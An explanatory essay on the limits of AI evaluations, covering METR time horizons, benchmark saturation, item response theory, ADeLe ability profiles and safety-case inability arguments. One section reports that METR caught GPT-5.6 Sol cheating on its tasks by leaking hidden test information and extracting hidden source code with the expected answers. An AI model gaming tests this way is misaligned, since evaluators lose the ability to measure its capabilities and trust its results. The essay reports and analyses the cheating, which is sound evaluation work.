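Some researchers also tested a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family was already out. In 4,014 papers where the stronger model was released within 90 days of the tested one, the median difference between the two was 12.63 points. That median depends heavily on GPT-4's release date, because in most of these papers the two models are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Moving the date by one day puts those pairs outside the 90-day window and lowers the median to 8.54.

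A bigger problem is that most papers don't give a test date. Only 877 of the 4,757 full texts with usable results, or 18.4%, state one. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the researchers ran the test 180 days before publication. The size of the gap depends heavily on this assumption:

| Papers and assumed test date | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| All scored papers, tested on the day of publication | 14.84 |
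| All scored papers, tested 180 days before | 10.45 |
| All scored papers, tested 365 days before | 3.83 |
| 746 papers that state their test date | 3.52 |

The last figure is the only one that doesn't require guessing dates, and it is about a third of the headline figure. It is close to the result for a one-year delay, so 180 days may be too short. Researchers who record the date may also be more careful in general and choose better models. Medical papers, for instance, state the date far more often than coding papers. There is good evidence that papers lag behind the best models even at the time of testing, but much weaker evidence that they typically lag by ten points.

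Abstracts often omit the model's name. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. They describe an imaginary medical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small model, without tools or web search, but reports in its abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A newspaper could shorten this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who read it would reasonably believe something the study never tested. Only 21.2% of full papers on models that can reason at length before answering disclose whether the researchers had switched reasoning on.

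Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a finding isn't false just because the model tested was behind the frontier. They did not rerun any of the studies on newer models, and a better model might fail the same test. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to use more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but found no such difference.

Even so, a reader in 2026 should discount old findings that AI cannot do something more heavily than old findings that it can. If GPT-4 could do a task in 2023, its successors probably can too, but its failures are a poor guide to what they can do. For new papers, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist. Its core items, which take about two sentences in the methods section, are the exact model version, the level of ability the claim is about and whether reasoning was on.

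### What a time horizon measures

The best-known attempt to track what AI can't yet do is the *time horizon*, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The time refers to how long a task takes a person. The name can lead people to confuse this with how long the AI works, which is usually much shorter on the tasks that agents complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from quality checks. An agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, within a limit on tokens and time, and the evaluators check afterwards whether it had enough tokens. METR fits a logistic curve to the results,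 which one can write as

logit(p) = a − b × log₂(t)

where p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The number b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, where logit(p) is 0, so it equals 2^(a/b). At 80% success, logit(p) is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/b). If b is 0.6, for example, this factor is about five, and a system with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of two.

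An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure therefore reflects both stable narrow failures and unreliable performance.

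A horizon also applies only to the task family that produced it. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software work, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. The human times used for comparison depend on who was tested. METR's human testers are unfamiliar with the project, like a new employee or a freelancer, so a two-hour task may take an experienced colleague much less time.

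A model's measured horizon changes when the task set changes, even if the model stays the same. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimates for existing models moved, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-5's horizon at about three hours after METR's revisions. Anyone quoting a horizon should therefore give the versions of both the suite and the model.

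Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most discussions treat each doubling of the horizon as an equal step, which is wrong for part of the range.

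### Why values above sixteen hours are unreliable

To estimate the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the system can do and longer ones that it mostly can't. Even the enlarged suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Once a system solves many of those, too few failures remain to locate the 50% point, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate a lot.

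This happened in February 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

The human task times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR more often had to guess the times for these tasks. METR (2026) calculated that errors in the task times probably inflate the 50% horizons of the best models. Correcting these errors might reduce those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

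If a model's estimated horizon on METR's old suite is 20 hours, that is good evidence that the model can do many tasks that take several hours, but very little evidence that it can't do a 40-hour task, because the suite had hardly any tasks that long.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that the ceiling results from the 50% threshold. He argues that current systems still fall short of 80% or 95% success on many of METR's tasks, and that software engineers need reliability. He is right that a suite can be too easy to locate the 50% point and still hard enough to locate the 80% point, which falls among shorter tasks. But METR found that its modelling choices affect 80% horizons more than 50% ones. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. A customer like the accountancy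 firm would do better to choose the required success rate first and then test enough tasks of the relevant length.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

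| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Every row uses the same runs. The upper end of the middle interval is nearly six years of work, at 2,000 working hours a year. The interval is so wide because excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

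A shop that wants honest work should count cheating as failure, because it received no usable work. But such a run is poor evidence that the model couldn't have done the task. On Harding and Sharadin's account, there would be reason to leave these runs out, since they were not attempts at the task, but then there is too little left to judge. As with Tally's truncated invoices, the best remedy would be to repair the tasks and run them again. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often models cheat, so changing the instructions might help.

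METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, describes an enlarged suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The last two accounts are second-hand, but they suggest that a ceiling of 16 hours was a limit of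 the old suite, not of the models.

### How quickly failures have expired

Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is, even for a specialist, to predict how long a failure will last. On 14 January 2026, when the leading model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, she predicted that the longest at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Although she didn't take that exact figure literally, Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

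FrontierMath Tier 4 is a benchmark of 50 research-level mathematics problems, designed to be very hard. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated.

The two percentages come from different sets of problems. By June 2026 Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems, so some of the early failures may have been due to faulty problems. But the corrections can't explain most of the change. If the same share of Tier 4 was faulty, about 29 of the original 50 problems were sound, and the best model of July 2025 solved only two or three problems in total.

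In ARC-AGI-2, a system must work out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2025, plain language models scored 0% and reasoning models scored in single digits. Eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. ARC Prize then moved on to the games of ARC-AGI-3, where scores were again very low at first. Because the games were a new kind of task, the low scores did not mean that systems had lost the ability to solve the grids.

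ARC Prize also cautions against overinterpreting success on its games, because these closed, predictable environments don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

Failures on real work have also become outdated, but less evenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By type of work, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for the systems that serve models to users. These differences are too large for a claim like "AI cannot do research tasks" to have a single expiry date.

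Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. He points out that a model had reached a 50% horizon of about five hours on METR's suite before the end of 2025, but in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed slightly more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour tasks. At least part of this gap arises because METR's tasks, as METR itself warns, are self-contained and easy to score, while OpenAI's researchers work with colleagues and a large existing code base. Naam's evidence counts against applying METR's horizons to all work, but it doesn't show that they are wrong for the tasks METR tested.

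### A weakness that has lasted

METR has repeatedly found that models are relatively weak at work where success is hard to define or check. In its first time-horizon paper, from March 2025, agents did worse on messier tasks. In follow-up work, agents' results were substantially worse when people judged the whole product than when automatic tests were used. The November 2026 update tested such work more directly. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

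The models of 2025 and late 2026 are several generations apart, which makes this weakness seem more lasting than the failures on mathematics and grids. A plausible cause is that *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, is easy to apply when a program can check the answer and hard when success is vague or takes months to confirm. But METR used different tests each time, so these results don't show whether models improved at messy work in between. They could have improved, because a gap between two kinds of work can persist while models get better at both.

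Long-term memory is a clearer case, because researchers used the same scale for successive models. *A Definition of AGI* gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero for storing new memories, although GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's. Both scored zero because models are designed so that their parameters stay fixed while people use them. If an evaluator knows why a system fails, and knows that the cause is still present, the verdict can still apply after several new versions. A score of zero alone would not justify that, as FrontierMath shows. The verdict would still cover only the model, not a system whose harness keeps notes.

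### A null result from the summer of 2025

Some studies test people with AI help, which takes much longer than running a benchmark. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, one group could use language models and the other only the internet. Participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together model a longer procedure in virology.

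In the group with language models, four of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core of the procedure, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference well within chance. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, but this was not statistically significant either. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

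The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to complete the whole procedure in the time they had. It can't establish that the models made no difference, because the interval includes both a moderate disadvantage and more than a doubling of success. So few people finished in either group that even a real improvement in completion would have been hard to detect.

The trial also can't show what novices could do with the models of late 2026, or with more practice using them. The models were more than six months old by the time the trial was published, and a long trial will nearly always have this problem. Hong and colleagues dealt with it well by putting "Mid-2025" in the title.

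### When to test again

A rough calculation shows how one might set a period of reliance in advance. If a system's 50% horizon is H, a task takes a person L, and horizons double every D months, the system should reach 50% success on such tasks after about

D × log₂(L/H) months.

With a horizon of one hour, a task of eight hours and a doubling time of four months, the formula gives a year. It assumes that the trend continues and that the task belongs to the family that METR measures. A year is also too long for anyone who worries about occasional successes, because on the curve with b = 0.6 the system already succeeds at 14% of eight-hour tasks on the first day. The claim that it "cannot" do them would therefore never have been strictly true.

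Evaluators and companies mostly use simpler rules, which depend on what has changed or how much time has passed. For example, after testing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create certain risks. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether this judgment still applied. It found no risk-critical changes in the model's architecture, training incentives or access to tools and resources, and it newly measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. METR therefore extended its judgment to the new model, though the reliability of such an extension depends on how "incremental" is defined.

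Company frameworks differ in when they require a new evaluation. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, ties evaluation mainly to changes: new frontier models, smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains, and major changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to train it further. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of improvements in training and elicitation. Version 3 of that policy, from February 2026, instead schedules risk reports on Anthropic's models every three to six months.

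The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, combines both approaches. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reason to believe that their justification for accepting its risks no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools. For their most capable models, they must also send an update at least every six months, unless nothing relevant about the model has changed or they will release a more capable model within a month. They must also state in advance what would invalidate their justification.

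That last requirement is the most useful one for verdicts of inability. If the rule were based only on the calendar, the accountancy firm could have relied on its September result in December, even though Tally had a new model inside it. A rule based only on version numbers wouldn't require a new test when a customer keeps version 2.1 but connects it to better tools, or when better elicitation gets more out of the same model. The firm could avoid both problems by adding one sentence to its verdict: "Test again after any change to the model, the harness or the tools, and in any case by 1 March 2027."

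## Can the pattern of results show whether a weakness is narrow or general?

The accountancy firm's verdict gives the number of tasks Tally failed, but not which ones. Suppose Tally calculates sales tax correctly and closes the month without mistakes, yet gets petty cash, the easier task, wrong every time. A system that was generally weak at bookkeeping would fail the hard tasks first. Failing easy tasks while passing hard ones suggests a narrower problem, and psychologists have a way to calculate how strong that evidence is.

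### Five failures on easy items

*Item response theory* (IRT) gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each test question, or item, a difficulty, b, on the same scale. In a common version, the chance of success is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The number a, called the *discrimination*, sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. Epoch AI fits a curve of this kind to each benchmark in its Capabilities Index. Where the curve is steep, a small gain in general capability raises the score a lot, so models will probably saturate that benchmark quickly. (The mixed models that Keller and colleagues recommend have the same shape, with one steepness for all questions.)

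If a is 1.5, a system of ability 2 should fail an item of difficulty 0 about 5% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that it fails five such items in a row is about 2 in 10 million. For a system of ability −1, the chance is about 37%. Five failures in a row are therefore unremarkable for a weak system but nearly impossible for a strong one, if a single ability describes the system.

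In practice the evaluator has to infer the ability from the results. Say the same system also passed ten harder items, all of difficulty 1:

| Description of the system | Chance of ten successes on the harder items | Chance of five failures on the easier items | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 2 | 13% | 2 in 10 million | 3 in 100 million |
| Ability 1.2, the single value that fits best | 0.4% | 6 in 100,000 | 2 in 10 million |
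| Ability −1 | 6 in 100 trillion | 37% | 2 in 100 trillion |
| Ability 2 on the harder items, −1 on the easier ones | 13% | 37% | 5% |

Assuming a single medium ability hardly improves the fit. The results are more than 200,000 times as likely with two abilities as with the best single ability. Adding a second ability will always fit the results at least as well, but it is very hard to attribute an improvement this large to the extra number alone.

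The five items therefore share either some special demand that the ten don't or a fault, such as a truncated page. The calculation can't show which, so the evaluator has to read the runs and then change the items one feature at a time. If all five involve a foreign currency, for example, the evaluator can rewrite the entries in the shop's own currency and see whether the system now gets them right.

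The calculation also assumes that the five items are independent and that they are known to be easy, and both assumptions often fail. If the items are near-copies of each other, failing all five is little more evidence than failing one, which a system of ability 2 would do one time in twenty. Items that people find easy may also be hard for every language model, in which case b is high and the failures are unsurprising. Evaluators usually estimate b from the results of other AI systems, so an "easy" item is usually one that other systems pass.

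The same idea applies to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, and Epoch AI uses this method for its index. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues against drawing strong conclusions from distances on such a scale. He compares it with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130, because the spacing comes from modelling assumptions. This objection matters less for the example above, which only uses the scale to calculate chances of success.

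### How ADeLe rates tasks and systems

IRT estimates an item's difficulty from the results of a particular group of systems, so the estimate can shift when evaluators add new systems. A new item also has no difficulty estimate until several systems have tried it. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) avoids both problems by rating what the tasks themselves demand. Its method, ADeLe, has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover other sources of difficulty. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the task is to have appeared in textbooks or online, and *volume* depends on how long the task takes a person.

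GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. It used rubrics that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with three examples per level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten should be able to solve a level 2 question, one in a hundred a level 3 question and one in a thousand a level 4 question.

Zhou and colleagues haven't calibrated the levels against real people, and one of their examples fits the rule badly. In the Sally–Anne puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, but most children can solve it by about age five. So it is safer to treat the levels as a ranking of difficulty than as an estimate of how many people could do a task.

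To estimate a model's ability on one scale, such as knowledge of natural science, they keep only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. Otherwise, failing a simple chemistry question because it included a hard calculation would lower the estimate of the model's scientific knowledge. They then plot the success rate at each level of demand, fit a falling logistic curve and find the level at which success would be 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, this left 3,785 questions and gave an ability of 4.3.

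The model got 62% of those questions right. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, this percentage would drop below 40%, but the model's ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level wouldn't have changed. A model with an ability of 4.3 will still fail some questions at level 3 and pass some at level 5.

The 18 abilities make up the model's *ability profile*, which an evaluator can compare with the demands of a task. The 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues gives an example with four scales, in which a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 attempts a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. An evaluator would expect the system to fail because its second ability is below the task's demand, while the other three are high enough. A narrow weakness would appear as one or two low abilities in an otherwise high profile, and general incapacity as a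 profile that is low nearly everywhere.

### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would get right. For each of 15 models, they trained a *random forest*, a method that combines many decision trees, on the ratings and the model's past results. They measured the forest's accuracy by *AUROC*, the chance that it gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

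| Questions to predict | AUROC, averaged over the 15 models |
|---|---|
| New questions from tasks seen in training | 0.84 |
| Questions from tasks left out of training | 0.81 |
| Questions from benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 |

Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to predict success from the text of the questions. It did as well as the ratings on tasks seen in training, but its score fell to 0.79 on left-out tasks and further on left-out benchmarks. Once the ratings exist, training the forest takes about four seconds per model, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model.

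Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is probably GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which isn't a percentage of correct predictions and was measured on tasks seen in training. The 0.75 figure is more relevant to predicting whether a system that failed on existing benchmarks will also fail on unfamiliar work. It is much better than guessing but still leaves considerable uncertainty.

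These results support the task ratings more directly than they support the ability profiles, because the forest never uses a profile. They also don't show that there are 18 separate abilities, since six of the scales predict almost as well as the full set, according to the preprint.

### Can language models reason?

ADeLe is most useful for explaining why researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the same ability. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, has abilities of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for learning and abstraction. It took four tests that their creators present as tests of reasoning:

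| Benchmark | Score | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.5% | Typically 2 for quantitative and 1 for logical reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Hard, otherwise similar |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but a lot of scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Around 4, and even 5 on some scales |

GSM8K and OlymMATH Hard test the same ability at different levels of difficulty, so a researcher who used only GSM8K would conclude that the model can reason, while one who used only OlymMATH Hard would conclude that it can't. The model probably lost many of its points on GPQA through gaps in its knowledge, so an evaluator who took that score as a measure of reasoning would mistake missing knowledge for poor reasoning.

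This explanation is plausible, but explaining four known scores is easier than predicting them. The 13.3% also seems low for the profile. An ability of 4.5 should give a better than even chance of success at a demand of 4, so the model must have lost points on the level 5 questions, on combinations of demands, or because of something the scales don't measure.

Many benchmarks mix up abilities in this way. Zhou and colleagues counted a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if its questions demanded that ability at a high enough average level and over a wide enough range. In a short article promoting the method, the ADeLe Team reports that nine of 14 benchmarks weren't sensitive to any of the abilities their designers wanted to measure. One, MedCalcBench, is supposed to test medical calculation but mostly tests whether a model can find the relevant details in a long patient note.

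A system can also look less able than it is when a test requires many correct answers at once. If one question contains ten simple sums and all ten must be right, a small chance of error on each sum becomes a larger chance of failing the question, even though no single sum is any harder. This may have happened in the longer puzzles of *The Illusion of Thinking*.

### What ADeLe's ratings leave out

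GPT-4o was one of the 15 models tested in the study, but it also rated the demands, helped remove bad questions, and graded answers together with a model from Anthropic. Zhou and colleagues dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because the two graders didn't clearly agree on GPT-4o's own answers. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, and the filtering may be part of the reason.

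To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 question-and-scale pairs, with three people rating each pair. GPT-4o agreed well with their consensus (0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good). This shows that GPT-4o applied the rubrics much as their authors did, though raters from outside the project would have been a better check. Ratings from DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company, predicted success similarly well, which offers some reassurance.

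The questions are also text only. Few are at level 5 or above, so the abilities of the strongest models are partly extrapolated. The estimates for understanding other minds are based on only about 300 questions. None of the study's 15 models worked as agents, and the newest were DeepSeek's small reasoning models, from January 2025.

The biggest limitation for an evaluator with an unexplained failure is that a profile can only show weaknesses on the scales it includes. ADeLe has no scale for handling foreign currencies, so if that is what Tally can't do, its profile will look fine. The evaluator would notice only that Tally keeps failing tasks whose rated demands are well within its abilities. This is the same warning sign as the five failures on easy items, and the remedy is again to vary the tasks.

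### How many abilities do language models have?

Zhou and colleagues chose their scales in advance. In *factor analysis*, researchers instead start with many systems' scores on many tests and look for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations between tests. If systems that do well on one test tend to do well on all of them, a single general factor may be enough. Psychologists have found such a factor in people's test results for more than a century.

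The number of factors found in language models varies between studies. Zhou and colleagues report in their supplement that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić and colleagues found only one. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI applied a related method, principal component analysis, to the data behind its index. The first component accounted for about half the variation in scores, and every benchmark counted positively towards it, so Epoch AI called it general capability.

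The second component was barely larger than random data would be expected to produce. Models that scored high on it tended to do well on tasks for agents and poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness", and GPT-5 scored lowest.

The choice of models can change these results even if the abilities stay the same. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of a shared part, which grows as developers improve their models generally, and a separate part unrelated to the other test. If V is the variance of the shared part divided by the variance of the separate part, the correlation between the tests is V/(V + 1). V might be 3 among models from many different years, giving a correlation of 0.75, but only 0.25 among models from a single year, giving a correlation of 0.2.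 The same two tests would then seem to measure one general ability in the first group and two nearly unrelated abilities in the second.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and it warns that a wide range of release dates among the models tested raises such correlations. METR's time-horizon results, for instance, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

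The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis also misses any ability that all the models have or all of them lack, because it can only detect differences between them. If every model in a study scored zero for storing new memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did in *A Definition of AGI*, no memory factor would appear, even though lacking that ability might prevent the models from doing many jobs. This makes factor analysis a poor way to find out what AI in general can't do.

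If most of the benchmarks test mathematics and reasoning, the general factor will tend to reflect mainly those skills. Few models have scores on every test, so Epoch AI filled in each missing score from the five most similar models. That is a sensible way to handle gaps, but it may make the scores look more alike than they are.

Even a real general factor could have more than one cause. Epoch AI describes a "deep" possibility, in which one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, and a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same correlations, but a failed test would have different implications. Failure at bookkeeping would be a bad sign for other office work in the deep case, while in the contingent case it might only mean that nobody had trained the model on ledgers.

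Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be a benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer had trained for, but outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

### What a single score hides

Language models could have only one to three underlying abilities and still be uneven in what they can do. A factor that accounts for half the variation leaves the other half unexplained, and that half can include a lot of unevenness. The ADeLe Team therefore goes too far in arguing that having so few underlying abilities is inconsistent with being uneven.

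On a typical benchmark, where the general factor explains half the variance, a system two standard deviations above average on that factor has an expected score about 1.4 standard deviations above average. If the rest of the variation follows a bell curve, the system still has a 2.3% chance of scoring below average on that benchmark. Across forty such benchmarks, it should score below average on about one. A single narrow failure in a strong system is therefore compatible with a strong general factor.

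A total score doesn't show whether a weakness is narrow or general. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) describe two systems with the same average score, one of which fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. They sensibly recommend looking at how success changes with difficulty. Their proposed measure of generality is less convincing, because it rates a system as more general the more tightly its successes cluster around one difficulty. By their formula, a system that succeeds at everything up to difficulty 4 is less general than one that succeeds at everything up to 2, and a system that succeeds only between 3 and 4 is more general than either.

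### Two systems with opposite weaknesses

Neuropsychologists have long inferred separate abilities from patterns of failure. Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories of facts, could still repeat a string of digits of normal length. On its own, this might only show that remembering something for an hour is harder than for a few seconds, so that general damage to memory affects the harder task first. But in 1970 Shallice and Warrington described a patient, K.F., who could reliably repeat only one or two digits and yet had normal long-term learning. Together, the two patients form a *double dissociation*, which is very hard to explain by different amounts of damage to a single ability.

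IRT shows why the second case adds so much. Suppose Tally succeeds at 95% of letters to clients and 18% of bookkeeping tasks. With the discrimination parameter *a* set to 1.5, a single ability of 1 would produce these results if letters have a difficulty of −1 and bookkeeping a difficulty of 2. Tally might therefore have no special problem with bookkeeping. Now suppose another product, Quill, succeeds at 18% of the letters and 95% of the bookkeeping. If one ability governed both tasks, Tally would need more of it than Quill to do better on letters, but less of it to do worse on bookkeeping. No choice of difficulties can make both true, as long as more ability never lowers a score.

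That last condition can fail, because a difference in one habit could produce opposite results. A tendency to write at length, for example, might help with letters and hurt with ledger entries. A difference in test conditions could do the same, for example if Quill's harness cuts off long letters. Searching through enough results will also turn up opposite patterns by chance. With twenty systems and ten benchmarks, there are 8,550 ways to choose two systems and two benchmarks, so an evaluator who finds a double dissociation by searching should confirm it on fresh tasks.

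Even a real double dissociation doesn't show that each ability has its own part of the system. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), Plaut damaged a neural network he had trained to read words. Damage in one place mainly affected abstract words, and severe damage in another mainly affected concrete ones, although no part of the network was devoted to either kind. Neuropsychologists also assume their patients' brains worked in much the same way before the damage. Two AI products may never have had a common design, so their opposite weaknesses may simply reflect different training.

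This last objection matters less when judging an AI's task failures than it does in brain science. The evaluator wants to know whether failure at one kind of task implies failure at another, and a double dissociation is good evidence that it doesn't have to, whatever the internal cause.

The best-known application to language models compares them with people. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues point out that some people with severe aphasia have lost most of their language but can still do arithmetic and play chess. The language models they considered had roughly the opposite pattern, with fluent grammar and patchy reasoning. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model can reason because it writes fluently, or that it can't because it writes clumsily. It is weaker evidence about how the two abilities are related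 inside a language model, because the aphasia cases come from human brains.

Claudiness doesn't necessarily show a double dissociation between models, which would require each model to beat the other on one of two kinds of task. Epoch AI calculated Claudiness after removing general capability, so it describes what a model is good at relative to its overall level. GPT-5 could beat an early Claude model on both mathematics and agent tasks and still count as relatively weak at agent tasks.

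Zhou and colleagues don't use the term, but their profiles contain a more promising case. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size and was higher in larger models. Quantitative and logical reasoning rose clearly in models trained to reason at length, even small ones. The two abilities respond to different changes that developers make on purpose, which is better evidence that the abilities are separate than opposite scores that someone happened to find. So if a small reasoning model fails a test full of obscure facts, the evaluator should supply the facts and retest it before concluding that it can't reason.

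## When does failing a test justify the claim that a system is not dangerous?

A claim that a system is harmless needs stronger evidence than a claim that it is bad at bookkeeping, although both usually start from the same kind of failed test. The accountancy firm loses only a little money if it wrongly concludes that Tally can't do bookkeeping and its staff go on entering invoices by hand. But when a developer wrongly concludes that a model can't help criminals break into a water company's computers, the mistake may harm other people. The developer also has a reason to want the model to fail, because a failed test removes an obstacle to release.

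### The inability argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea, which several British industries use, to advanced AI and described four kinds of argument. An *inability argument* is that the system could not cause the harm even if nobody restricted it. A control argument is that the developer's safeguards would prevent the harm, and a trustworthiness argument is that the system would behave well even though it could do harm. A deference argument relies on the judgment of other AI systems that people have reason to trust.

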